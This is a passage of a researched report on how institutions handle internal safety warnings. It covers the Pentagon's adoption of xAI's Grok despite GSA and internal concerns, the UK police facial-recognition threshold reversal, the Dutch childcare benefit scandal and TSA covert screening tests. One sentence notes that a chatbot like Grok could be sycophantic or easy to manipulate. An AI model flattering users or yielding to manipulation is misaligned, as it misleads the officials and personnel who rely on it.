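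It is also unclear how far up the Pentagon the warnings went. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, says that Johnson's memos reportedly received "little to no attention". The Journal reports only that his team sent them up the chain. If a subordinate stopped the memos before they reached the person who approved the agreement, that person didn't overrule the warnings.

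GSA seems to have kept the finding from its customers. The Journal reports that the testers sent their report to top GSA officials, but doesn't mention anyone sending it to the agencies that could buy Grok. Unless somebody warned them privately, those agencies learned about it from a newspaper. GSA may have thought the report too preliminary to share, or worried that attackers would use its details, but Gruenbaum's statement gave neither reason. A one-page warning with only the main conclusion would have avoided most of the risk of helping attackers.

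Federal purchasing rules give buyers only limited help. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticised a December 2025 White House memo for letting AI vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Some critics think officials had no right to overrule such concerns. Branch argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that, under White House guidance, agencies should stop using an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately control. He wrote mainly about the sexualised images, and he works for Public Citizen, which has campaigned to keep Grok out of government. He rejects the objection that every model has flaws, saying that problems elsewhere don't excuse Grok's. He reads the guidance as letting officials keep using Grok only if they can show that they have controlled the risks,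 and he wants agencies to suspend it while they find out whether they can.

Publishing the GSA report would have helped agencies decide whether to buy Grok. It might have had little effect on the decisions of Wiles, who already had Forst's warning, or of any Pentagon official who had read the memos. A rule requiring officials to give written reasons for overruling a safety finding would probably have been more useful in those cases.

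### Warren's letter and what happened next

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with ten questions and requests on 15 March 2026 (Warren, 2026). She asked for answers by 30 March, in unclassified form where possible. She requested the xAI agreement and the Pentagon's communications with Musk and the company. She also asked for a summary of each concern that GSA, the NSA and Johnson had raised, what the Pentagon had done about them, and details of any standard testing of Grok.

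Her most useful request was for all communications about Grok between the Pentagon, GSA and the NSA, which might show whether the people who approved classified use had already seen the GSA finding. In late July, her office's web page about the letter still mentioned no reply. Senators' offices rarely update old press releases, so Hegseth may have replied privately, but no public reply has resolved that question.

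Civilian agencies showed little interest in Grok. In May, Reuters examined the government's 2025 inventories of AI use and found more than 400 entries that named a supplier. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models. Safety concerns may have deterred some agencies, but Grok was on GSA's list for only about three months of 2025. The inventories are also inconsistent and usually omit national security uses.

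The Pentagon went ahead and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August to GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department was "moving at wartime speed". Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data. The standard covers the security of the computing environment, so a chatbot could meet it and still be sycophantic or easy to manipulate.

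## The match threshold in UK police facial recognition

In autumn 2024, British police chiefs changed the match threshold in their facial recognition software to reduce its bias. They reversed the change within weeks, after forces complained that the software was giving them fewer suspects. The chiefs left a clearer record of how they handled a safety finding than the officials who approved Grok for classified use, who never publicly explained why they accepted the risk.

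### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. A trained officer can submit a still from footage of an unknown suspect, and software made by Cognitec compares it with those photographs. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

The software gives each custody photograph a score for how closely it resembles the suspect and lists the best matches in order. Police can set a match threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to be listed. Without a threshold, every search returns somebody, even if police have never photographed the suspect. A high threshold leaves many searches with no matches.

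If the threshold is too high, the software may leave out the right person, and the crime may go unsolved. If it is too low, the list may include strangers who happen to look like the suspect, and police may investigate them for someone else's crime.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office and the police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, and *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, whom London's police had recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, to search a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs. The collection included the volunteer's own photograph in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, so any match above the threshold in the second set was false.

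| Threshold | Correct match returned | False-positive rate, everyone | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures that newspapers quoted most, 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, apply only at a threshold of 0.80. Among Black volunteers at that setting, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The white rate is so low that its margin of error is as large as the rate itself, so an exact ratio between the groups would be unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

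Results also differ by ethnicity at a strict threshold. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers.

Both kinds of error are probably more common in real searches. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often have only a blurred still from a security camera. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances to turn up a lookalike.

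The Home Office wrote that the software returned the correct match in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police", but didn't publish that setting. If the figure comes from the same test, the table suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because at 0.85 the software found the correct match in only 97.4% of searches. The summary described the bias as affecting some groups "in a limited set of circumstances" and gave no false-positive rate, so readers had to open the laboratory's full report to learn how often the software picked out the wrong person.

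### The threshold goes up and comes down

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. After the council ordered a higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

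Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. It also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and a complaint that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful.

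The police inspectorate later gave slightly different dates, but in both accounts the safer setting didn't last long. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports the inspectorate's finding that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month.

### Why fewer leads looked like failure

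A lead is a possible match, and it may be a match to the wrong person. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the suspect's photograph is in the database for half of them. With the laboratory's error rates, they would get roughly these results:

| Threshold | Searches leading to the right person | Searches leading only to strangers | Total with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 499 | 163 | 662 |
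| 0.80 | 495 | 14 | 509 |
| 0.90 | 460 | 0 | 460 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes 153 leads, only four of which pointed to the right person. The other 149 would have wasted officers' time and put strangers under suspicion. A force that counts only leads might see the drop and decide that the software had stopped working properly. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 is a harder choice, because police would lose 35 correct leads to get rid of 14 false ones.

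The real fall, from 56% to 14%, was much steeper than in this example. The inspectorate found that both false and successful matches had decreased, so the forces that complained had lost good leads as well as bad ones. But we can't tell from the percentages how many of each they lost. The change had made the software much less useful if blurred pictures of the right people were now scoring just below the threshold, but it had mainly saved work if most of the lost matches were strangers.

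With fairly little work, police could have taken a few hundred solved cases, where they already knew who the suspect was, and run each search at both thresholds. This would have shown how many offenders the higher threshold missed, and the council could have based its decision on that. No such comparison is public. The exact threshold the council chose is not public either, so it is unclear whether anyone considered a compromise such as 0.85. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the remaining false matches and lost fewer than 2% of the correct ones.

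Pressure to meet a target encourages errors that the target doesn't count. Inspection targets reward tests that miss violations, and police who count leads have a reason to tolerate false matches. If they counted only wrongful arrests, they would have a reason to tolerate missed matches instead. They could raise the threshold until the software hardly ever produced a match, and the offenders it missed would not appear in their figures.

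Live facial recognition uses cameras to scan passers-by for wanted people. In its guidance *Key performance metrics*, the College of Policing, which trains officers, warns forces and suppliers against focusing too much on how many people a system recognises, because false alerts may rise to a level they can't manage.

There is no public evidence that forces had a formal target for leads from the Police National Database, but they were under pressure to use it more. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's tests in winter 2023 alongside work to "significantly increase" facial recognition searching. The police inspectorate later urged forces to exceed the roughly 250,000 searches they had run in 2024. A setting that removed three-quarters of the results would have made it harder to persuade officers to use the system.

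### The case for the lower threshold

The police have a serious argument, because a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified, and he may attack someone else. Police also use the searches to identify missing people and the dead. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (2026), the inspectorate HMICFRS called the technology a valuable tool when officers use it appropriately. It also noted a benefit for privacy, since forces that can search the database have less need to circulate a suspect's picture through the media.

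A false match also doesn't have to lead to an arrest. The officer who runs the search compares the faces, and an investigating officer checks any match and looks for other evidence. If they do this well, a low threshold may be better than a high one, because officers can reject false matches and the software is less likely to leave out the suspect. By November 2025, the police chiefs' council had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests from these searches.

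This defence depends on how well officers check the matches, which the laboratory didn't test. Checking is hard because the software selects strangers who resemble the suspect. The inspectorate found that some less experienced investigators didn't know they had to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology and acted inappropriately, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The Home Office had pointed to reissued training as a response to the bias, but nearly two-thirds of the 779 database users it surveyed couldn't remember any training on facial recognition in the past year.

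The absence of reported wrongful arrests is fairly weak evidence that the bias did no harm, because many forces don't check. National rules require them to audit 1% of their searches. Two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more, but 22 sent in an incomplete return or none. The inspectorate couldn't say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. When the laboratory's report came out, police and crime commissioners, who oversee forces locally, also said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design", as Quinn reported in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

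The threshold decision may have contributed to an arrest soon afterwards. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. He spent ten hours in a cell before officers questioned him. Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that facial recognition had flagged him, and that Thames Valley Police later admitted his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. But their review failed to protect him, which undermines the argument for human review. Prospect doesn't say which database police searched, so his arrest may not have resulted from the threshold decision.

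The inspectorate also found that forces generally couldn't show that facial recognition had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to judge what it contributed to investigations. This weakens the police's argument just as much. The technology may well be useful, but forces hadn't measured the benefit that the council wanted to recover when it gave up a measured reduction in bias.

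### More than a year of silence

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had found out only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

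The delay may have an innocent explanation. The published report is dated October 2025, so officials may have been waiting for a final version. They may also have wanted a replacement ready before they announced the fault. But in 2024 the police chiefs considered the findings reliable enough to change a national setting, and officials could have told the ICO in confidence at the same time.

The police chiefs who controlled the threshold had the finding. But the ICO, the regulator that could have questioned the reversal while it was happening, didn't have it, and neither did the people whose photographs were in the database. This fits the definition of suppression by delay and restriction, even if nobody intended to mislead the ICO. The post of biometrics commissioner was also vacant for almost a year until November 2025. The new commissioner, William Webster, responded to the report by calling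 for timely publication of such research.

The Home Office released the findings together with plans to expand police use of facial recognition. In its summary, it said the police had "acted on the findings" by reissuing training and guidance and updating their equality assessments. It didn't mention that the police had also raised the threshold and then lowered it again, which the public learned from journalists a few days later.

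### A better algorithm and a promised law

The trade-off between false matches and missed suspects depends partly on the software. Police use a version of Cognitec's software from 2020, and the company has since released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that Idemia's algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones across a wide range of thresholds, for every group.

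In response to the reversal, Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, had asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. The Idemia result suggests that they don't have to. But the laboratory tested both products on the same fairly easy pictures, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee good results with grainy footage.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the new software in police work early in 2026. By November 2026 it planned to make the software available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complained that month that police were still using the old algorithm at biased settings. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in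 use.

The government consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It wanted clearer safeguards, but also wanted to give police the confidence to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale" (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2025). On 26 January, while the consultation was still open, the home secretary announced that the number of vans with live facial recognition cameras would rise from 10 to 50 (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*).

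In its response on 4 November 2026, the government promised a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to monitor police, enforce standards and pause deployments. Police would have to show independent evidence that their technology doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race. Ministers plan to put the framework in the Police Reform Bill, so none of this is yet law.

Such evidence protects people only if it covers the threshold that police use. When the laboratory raised the Idemia threshold well above the recommended range, the software found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers. When it lowered the threshold far enough, false matches returned and were more common for people under 42. A force could therefore buy software that passed the test and later choose a setting at which it would have failed.

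## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some of them lost a home or a job. By March 2026 about 69,000 people had applied for redress, and the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

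The authority used software to help choose whose claims to check, but the internal warning it failed to act on was about the conduct of its own staff. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, the legal adviser to its benefits department, told managers that the department had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Parliament didn't see her memo until October 2020.

### How parents came under suspicion

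The benefits department introduced a self-learning risk model in 2013. The model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, then gave new claims a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff got no explanation of why a claim had scored highly, so they would have had trouble noticing a bad reason.

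One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A low income could also raise a parent's score. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

A self-learning model can rate a group as riskier because officials checked it more often in the past. Suppose two equally large groups of parents each make mistakes in 10% of their claims. Officials check 300 claims from the first group and find 30 mistakes, but check only 100 from the second and find 10. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct will learn that the first group makes three times as many mistakes. Developers can avoid this by having officials check a random sample of claims and training the model on that sample.

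Parents could also come under suspicion without the model. In 2013, after a scandal over Bulgarian gangs that claimed Dutch benefits, parliament passed a tougher law and the tax authority set up an anti-fraud team known as CAF. The team investigated intermediaries, such as agencies that match parents with childminders. *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), an investigation that the finance ministry commissioned from the accounting firm PwC, describes a case in which an official pulled data on an agency's customers after a tip from a municipal health service. The data included the customers' first and second nationalities and any date of immigration.

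Menno Snel, then the junior finance minister, told parliament in 2019 that nationality had not been a criterion for opening these cases, because they always began with outside tips. By his own account, though, the team's summary of each case included the parents' nationality, and from 2016 officials used that summary to decide whether to investigate further, a step his defence does not cover.

The anti-fraud teams were also expected to recover enough money to justify their cost. Amnesty argued that this gave them a reason to recover as much as possible, whether or not their accusations were right. One parent who won in court was entitled to €7,112 for the first eight months of 2014. If the authority had reclaimed that amount from each of the 232 families in her group of cases, it could have reported about €1.65 million in recoveries, even if every family was innocent. Compensation came much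 later, and victims have received just over €40,000 each on average, or roughly €1.7 billion in total.

### Harsh law and official choices

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of care, and parents pay the rest. Until 2019 the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who received €10,000 in benefit and owed the childminder another €1,500, but could prove payment of only €1,200 of that, could lose the whole €10,000.

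The courts long accepted this reading of the law. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned it on 23 October 2019, according to *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a review of the affair by two members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The government has since accepted that the authority should have interpreted the law differently.

The law did not require some of the officials' worst decisions. In the anti-fraud cases, they often stopped a family's benefit before investigating and before the parents' deadline for sending in evidence had passed. Parents then had to pay the full cost of childcare or stop using it. Officials could also cancel the benefit retroactively and demand repayment.

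The model influenced whom officials checked, the law could turn a small shortfall into a huge debt, and officials decided how to treat the parents in the meantime. The official total of 43,000 victims doesn't separate these causes, so calling them all victims of an algorithm would be wrong. Palmen's memo concerned a case that began with health service reports about a childminding agency, so its main criticisms would have applied without the risk model.

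### The 2017 memo

Palmen joined the benefits department in September 2016 to build up its legal expertise. A few months later a manager asked her to look into the agency case, which officials called CAF-11 or "Hawaii". The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, had begun to investigate the case. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State rejected the department's appeal against a parent in the case, ruling that the department had stopped the parent's benefit carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments.

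Palmen wrote her memo two days later. She thought the case against the agency had been strong, but that the department had ruined it by breaking the law. The department had stopped the benefits of about 300 people on the wrong legal grounds and left objections unanswered for two years. She wrote that it had acted *laakbaar*, or reprehensibly. She advised managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer them compensation in a settlement.

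On 13 March Palmen sent the memo to her manager, who forwarded it to a colleague. The colleague was alarmed and wrote that this would become an exceptionally big issue, but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The revised sentence said that the department could or should have made a different choice. The memo still criticised the decision, but it no longer showed that managers had gone to court without asking their own legal adviser.

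The management team discussed the memo briefly at an away day on 14 March. Nobody sent it to the team's secretary, so it wasn't filed with the team's papers. The minutes mention the court ruling but not the memo. The department's director didn't tell the head of the tax authority about the memo, and later said this was to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

The managers did act on the case. One group began to redesign how the department made decisions in anti-fraud cases, and another negotiated with a lawyer for some of the parents. The second group rejected the settlement Palmen had suggested because parents would have to give up their right to appeal, and some might be entitled to more. That was a reasonable concern, but the group also insisted that parents first prove their claims with documents. The lawyer objected that such demands had already caused many of the problems, and she suspended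 the talks in June. PwC found no minutes of the group's meetings.

Palmen had left in May, partly because managers had decided to place her legal role below the management team. In August the Ombudsman found that the department had treated the 232 families far too harshly, but the tax authority kept fighting parents in court for years.

### How the memo stayed out of sight

In June 2019 a new internal review found that the original fraud investigation had been unsound. Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. An official contacted Palmen, who sent the memo again on 4 June.

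The next day, another official asked a colleague not to circulate the memo further or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's history clean. New copies could have confused a search for who had received the memo in 2017, but the instruction also made the memo harder for later investigators to find. A draft briefing for Snel mentioned the memo, but on 7 June officials replaced that page with one about the childminding agency. PwC found no clear explanation for the change. Interviewees thought it was probably made because the memo had never reached the ministry's top officials.

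The memo stayed out of several searches and investigations:

| Occasion | Why the memo didn't come out |
|---|---|
| IT auditors' search, autumn 2018 | They searched shared drives by file and folder name, and Palmen had saved it on a personal drive |
| Freedom-of-information request, November 2019 | The ministry released a note that listed the draft briefing pages, but not the pages themselves |
| Government audit, March 2020 | The auditors learned of it two days before publishing and decided it added nothing new |
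| Request from the parliamentary inquiry, August 2020 | Palmen submitted it, but an official held it back because it hadn't reached the authority's deputy head or anyone above |

The official who withheld the memo in August 2020 was following the terms of the inquiry's request. But under those terms, managers who failed to pass a warning upwards also kept it from parliament. To find out why ministers didn't hear about a problem, an inquiry needs access to the warnings that never reached them.

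The 2017 internal memo came to light because officials had archived an old draft briefing. On 14 October 2020 the ministry sent parliament a batch of documents, one page of which mentioned the memo. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who had pursued the affair for years, asked for it the next day. Parliament received a redacted copy on 20 October, and the inquiry received the full text on 28 October, less than two months before it published its report.

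PwC found that 24 officials had received the memo by email before Omtzigt asked for it, but found no sign that Snel, the finance minister or the ministry's most senior officials were among them. Interviewees said the memo had mattered little in 2019, because the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report had already made its contents known.

The two MPs who reviewed PwC's work for the Tweede Kamer were not convinced. They thought it extraordinarily unlikely that so many people had overlooked the memo by accident, and blamed the tax authority's attitude to openness. They also argued that the memo added something because it called the department's behaviour reprehensible, while one official commission had written mainly about the harshness of the system. One of the two, Omtzigt, was not a neutral reviewer. But their point about the memo is a good one, since officials can blame parliament for a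 harsh law but have to answer for their own reprehensible conduct.

It is still unclear how much senior people knew in 2017. In an internal email from October 2020, one of the managers claimed that the head of the tax authority and the junior minister had followed the response to the memo and agreed with it. None of PwC's interviewees confirmed this, and the manager refused to be interviewed.

Managers restricted the finding to a small group and didn't follow its main advice. The parents spent years without a document that could have helped them in court. This had the effect of suppressing the finding, whether or not anyone intended it. No document shows anyone ordering a cover-up, and poor filing explains part of what happened.

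### What ministers said about parliament

On 21 April 2021 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a story based on secret cabinet minutes. It reported in the headline, which the Minister-President (2021) quoted in his answers to MPs, that ministers had complained bitterly about critical members of parliament. Five days later the cabinet released all the minutes it had given to the parliamentary inquiry, a very unusual step.

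The main dispute was about a motion in late 2019 by Omtzigt, who wanted a complete account of who had made which decisions in the anti-fraud cases, what information they had used and which actions had been unlawful. Ministers discussed the motion and agreed not to detail what individual officials had done. They also kept to a long-standing policy of not normally giving parliament documents written for internal discussion.

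Prime Minister Mark Rutte defended this in a letter published as Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Reikwijdte van artikel 68 Grondwet* (2021). He denied that ministers had withheld information for political reasons. He argued that ministers should answer for officials because officials can't defend themselves in parliament. He also said the cabinet had told parliament about both limits in November 2019. Rutte therefore confirmed that ministers had chosen to provide less than the motion asked for, and disputed only their motive.

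The minutes also contain more innocent exchanges. The version without speakers' names records that in May 2019 a minister asked whether the government would address all of Omtzigt's questions, and the answer was yes (Ministerraad (2019)).

Omtzigt belonged to the Christian Democrats, one of the four parties in Rutte's coalition. The coalition had started with only 76 of the 150 seats, so it had more reason than a government with a large majority to want its critical members to stay quiet. In a Tweede Kamer debate on 29 April, the opposition leader Geert Wilders alleged that critical coalition MPs were being muzzled. He said that two Christian Democrat ministers had put a lot of time into *sensibiliseren* (sensitising) Omtzigt, and that someone had reminded a critical MP from Rutte's own party of the importance of coalition unity.

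Wilders was attacking the government, and "sensitising" an MP might only mean explaining a difficult problem to him. Rutte gave an innocent reason for such discussions in his letter, writing that a cabinet regularly talks about what individual MPs think because it needs support in parliament. But ministers had power over the careers of members of their own parties, so even a friendly conversation is hard to treat as neutral. They don't seem to have succeeded with Omtzigt, who asked for the Palmen memo a year later.

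### What the inquiries found

The parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") on 17 December 2020. It concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld it for years. Rutte's cabinet resigned over the report in January 2021.

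A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law") in February 2024. It again found failures in government, parliament and the courts, and warned that a similar scandal could happen.

Staff told PwC that the law left them little discretion, that the number of claims forced the department to automate most of its work, and that most jobs there required only a basic vocational qualification. Judges had also ruled for years that the all-or-nothing approach was lawful. This partly excuses the junior staff who applied the rule, but not the managers who learned in March 2017 that their department had broken the law and still insisted on more paperwork from the parents.

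### Registers, internal documents and redress

In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. Outsiders need to know a system exists before they can ask how often it wrongly flags people, so a complete register would be useful. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, found that the register included only 5% of the AI systems it had identified in central government. Agencies hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems the court identified.

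The cabinet also promised in January 2021 to publish the internal notes behind ministers' decisions whenever it sends a document to parliament, including officials' personal views on policy. This was a large change from the rule Rutte defended, but it probably wouldn't have exposed Palmen's memo, because the memo never became part of a minister's papers. The ministry has also tried to collect warnings from staff more systematically and to keep better records. In December 2022 the two MPs welcomed this work but thought it was unfinished, and they had little confidence that the tax authority would be more open next time.

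Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress in December 2024. By February 2026 every recognised victim had received an assessment and at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). About 7,400 parents were contesting their assessments.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, and the government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation handling most of these claims completes about 300 a month, and that Palmen wants at least 675. Parents can get a faster offer through a government website, but four in five choose the foundation, where they can first tell someone their story. Palmen has good reason to want more speed because some families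 have waited for years, but the number of claims completed each month doesn't measure whether parents got the right amount.

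## Covert tests of US airport screening

Middle managers didn't pass Sandra Palmen's warning up to their superiors. In a dispute over US airport screening, by contrast, a warning reached the head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within seven weeks, and she then decided who else could read it. The dispute doesn't involve AI, but it concerns the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens airline passengers and one of the few government bodies whose miss rate auditors have measured repeatedly.

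### How a covert test works

Auditors pose as passengers and try to carry fake weapons or simulated explosives through a checkpoint without the officers knowing it is a test. If an item gets through, the auditors record a miss. They can also record why, since the remedy may be to replace a scanner that raised no alarm or to train an officer who ignored one. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reports that tests in 2017 exposed weaknesses in the equipment and the officers' work.

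The results apply to the items the auditors carried, the ways they hid them, and the checkpoints they visited. Auditors who suspect a weak spot will probably aim for it, so they may get through more often than an ordinary smuggler. A well-prepared attacker might do better still. The tests can't measure how many real weapons get through, because nobody knows how many passengers carry one. They also can't be used to estimate the odds of a successful attack, which depend on watchlists, cockpit doors and the other people on the plane as well. Auditors who carry only forbidden items learn nothing about how often the scanners flag harmless ones.

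Covert tests can reveal some gaps without measuring a precise miss rate. If a type of scanner can't detect objects inside shoes, a few attempts with something hidden in a shoe should be enough to reveal the problem.

Warning screening officers about a covert test can ruin it. In 2009, Defense Daily covered an investigation into a message on a TSA network that described covert testers and their methods, including altered boarding passes. A senior TSA official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general's office that it had compromised the tests the office was running.

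### Results from 2001 to 2017

The best-known results reached the public through a whistleblower and through leaks, so they are less reliable than figures from a published audit.

| Tests | Reported result | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team, before September 2001 | Testers got through up to 90% of the time | Bogdan Dzakovic's testimony in 2003 |
| DHS inspector general, 2015 | 67 misses in 70 attempts (96%) | A leak to ABC News |
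| DHS inspector general, 2017 | About 80% missed | An unnamed source who spoke to ABC News |

The 90% figure comes from Dzakovic himself, a leader of the FAA's "red team", which tested airport security before TSA existed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he filed a whistleblower complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles such disclosures. He said managers had told the team not to write up some findings and not to return to airports that had done badly. The resulting investigation confirmed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the team and endangered the public, but didn't confirm that anyone had deliberately suppressed the team's findings.

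Another former FAA agent, Brian Sullivan, describes a sting at Boston's Logan Airport five months before the attacks. He told WBZ-TV, in *Is the TSA making airport security more convenient*, that his group could get anything through the checkpoints the hijackers later used. His account agrees with Dzakovic's but doesn't give the number of attempts.

The 2015 figure is more precise, but it comes from the leak because the inspector general kept the count classified. CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* says only that screeners failed in the "vast majority" of attempts at 15 airports. If the leaked count is right, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 88% to 99%, so chance can't explain the result.

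The results didn't surprise TSA. John Roth, then the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the agency's own covert tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Those tests apparently hadn't been enough to prompt an overhaul of screening. After the leak, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson ordered one and had TSA's officers retrained. Publicity may have pushed him to act, or the inspector general's findings might have been enough without it.

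The evidence for the 2017 figure is the weakest. International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* repeats it from ABC News, and nobody has said how many attempts it covers. If it is accurate, screeners still missed four items in five after two years of reform. The figure might reflect a slight improvement by screeners, or only a change in what the auditors carried. The inspector general made eight recommendations and, together with the head of TSA, briefed the House Homeland Security Committee behind closed doors. Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, publicly called the briefing disturbing but revealed no details. The auditors, the agency and Congress all had the secret finding, as is normal for a classified audit.

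### The decision on shoes

From 2006, TSA made passengers take off their shoes at the checkpoint. The rule was a response to Richard Reid, who tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami in December 2001. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the rule on 8 July 2025.

DHS said the change would "increase hospitality for travelers" and shorten waits, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). DHS also said new technology and other layers of security would keep standards the same. Travellers liked the change, and people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal considered it Noem's most popular initiative. Travellers could see the shorter queues at once, but only a test or an attack would reveal whether checkpoints were missing more prohibited items.

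A source briefed on the decision told CBS News that nobody had directly consulted TSA before the announcement. It is unclear how much testing or risk analysis DHS had done.

The inspector general's auditors then tested the checkpoints. Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy* quotes the Journal's report that "some" of TSA's full-body scanners can't scan shoes, which the Journal attributed to people familiar with the findings. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* repeats the story but says "most" scanners. That is probably a mistake, because the Journal wrote that most passengers go through full-body scanners and that some of those scanners have the fault. The fault mattered less under the old rule, when passengers sent their shoes through the X-ray machine with their bags. No miss rate from these tests is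 public.

On 26 August 2025 Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem a "seven-day letter". Inspectors general rarely use these letters, which report especially serious problems and which the head of the department must by law send to Congress, with comments, within seven days. Cuffari sent it before finishing the audit, so Noem learned of the gap when her policy was only seven weeks old. The simplest fix would have been to restore the old rule, but travellers would have noticed at once, and she would have had to explain why.

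### Thirteen permitted readers

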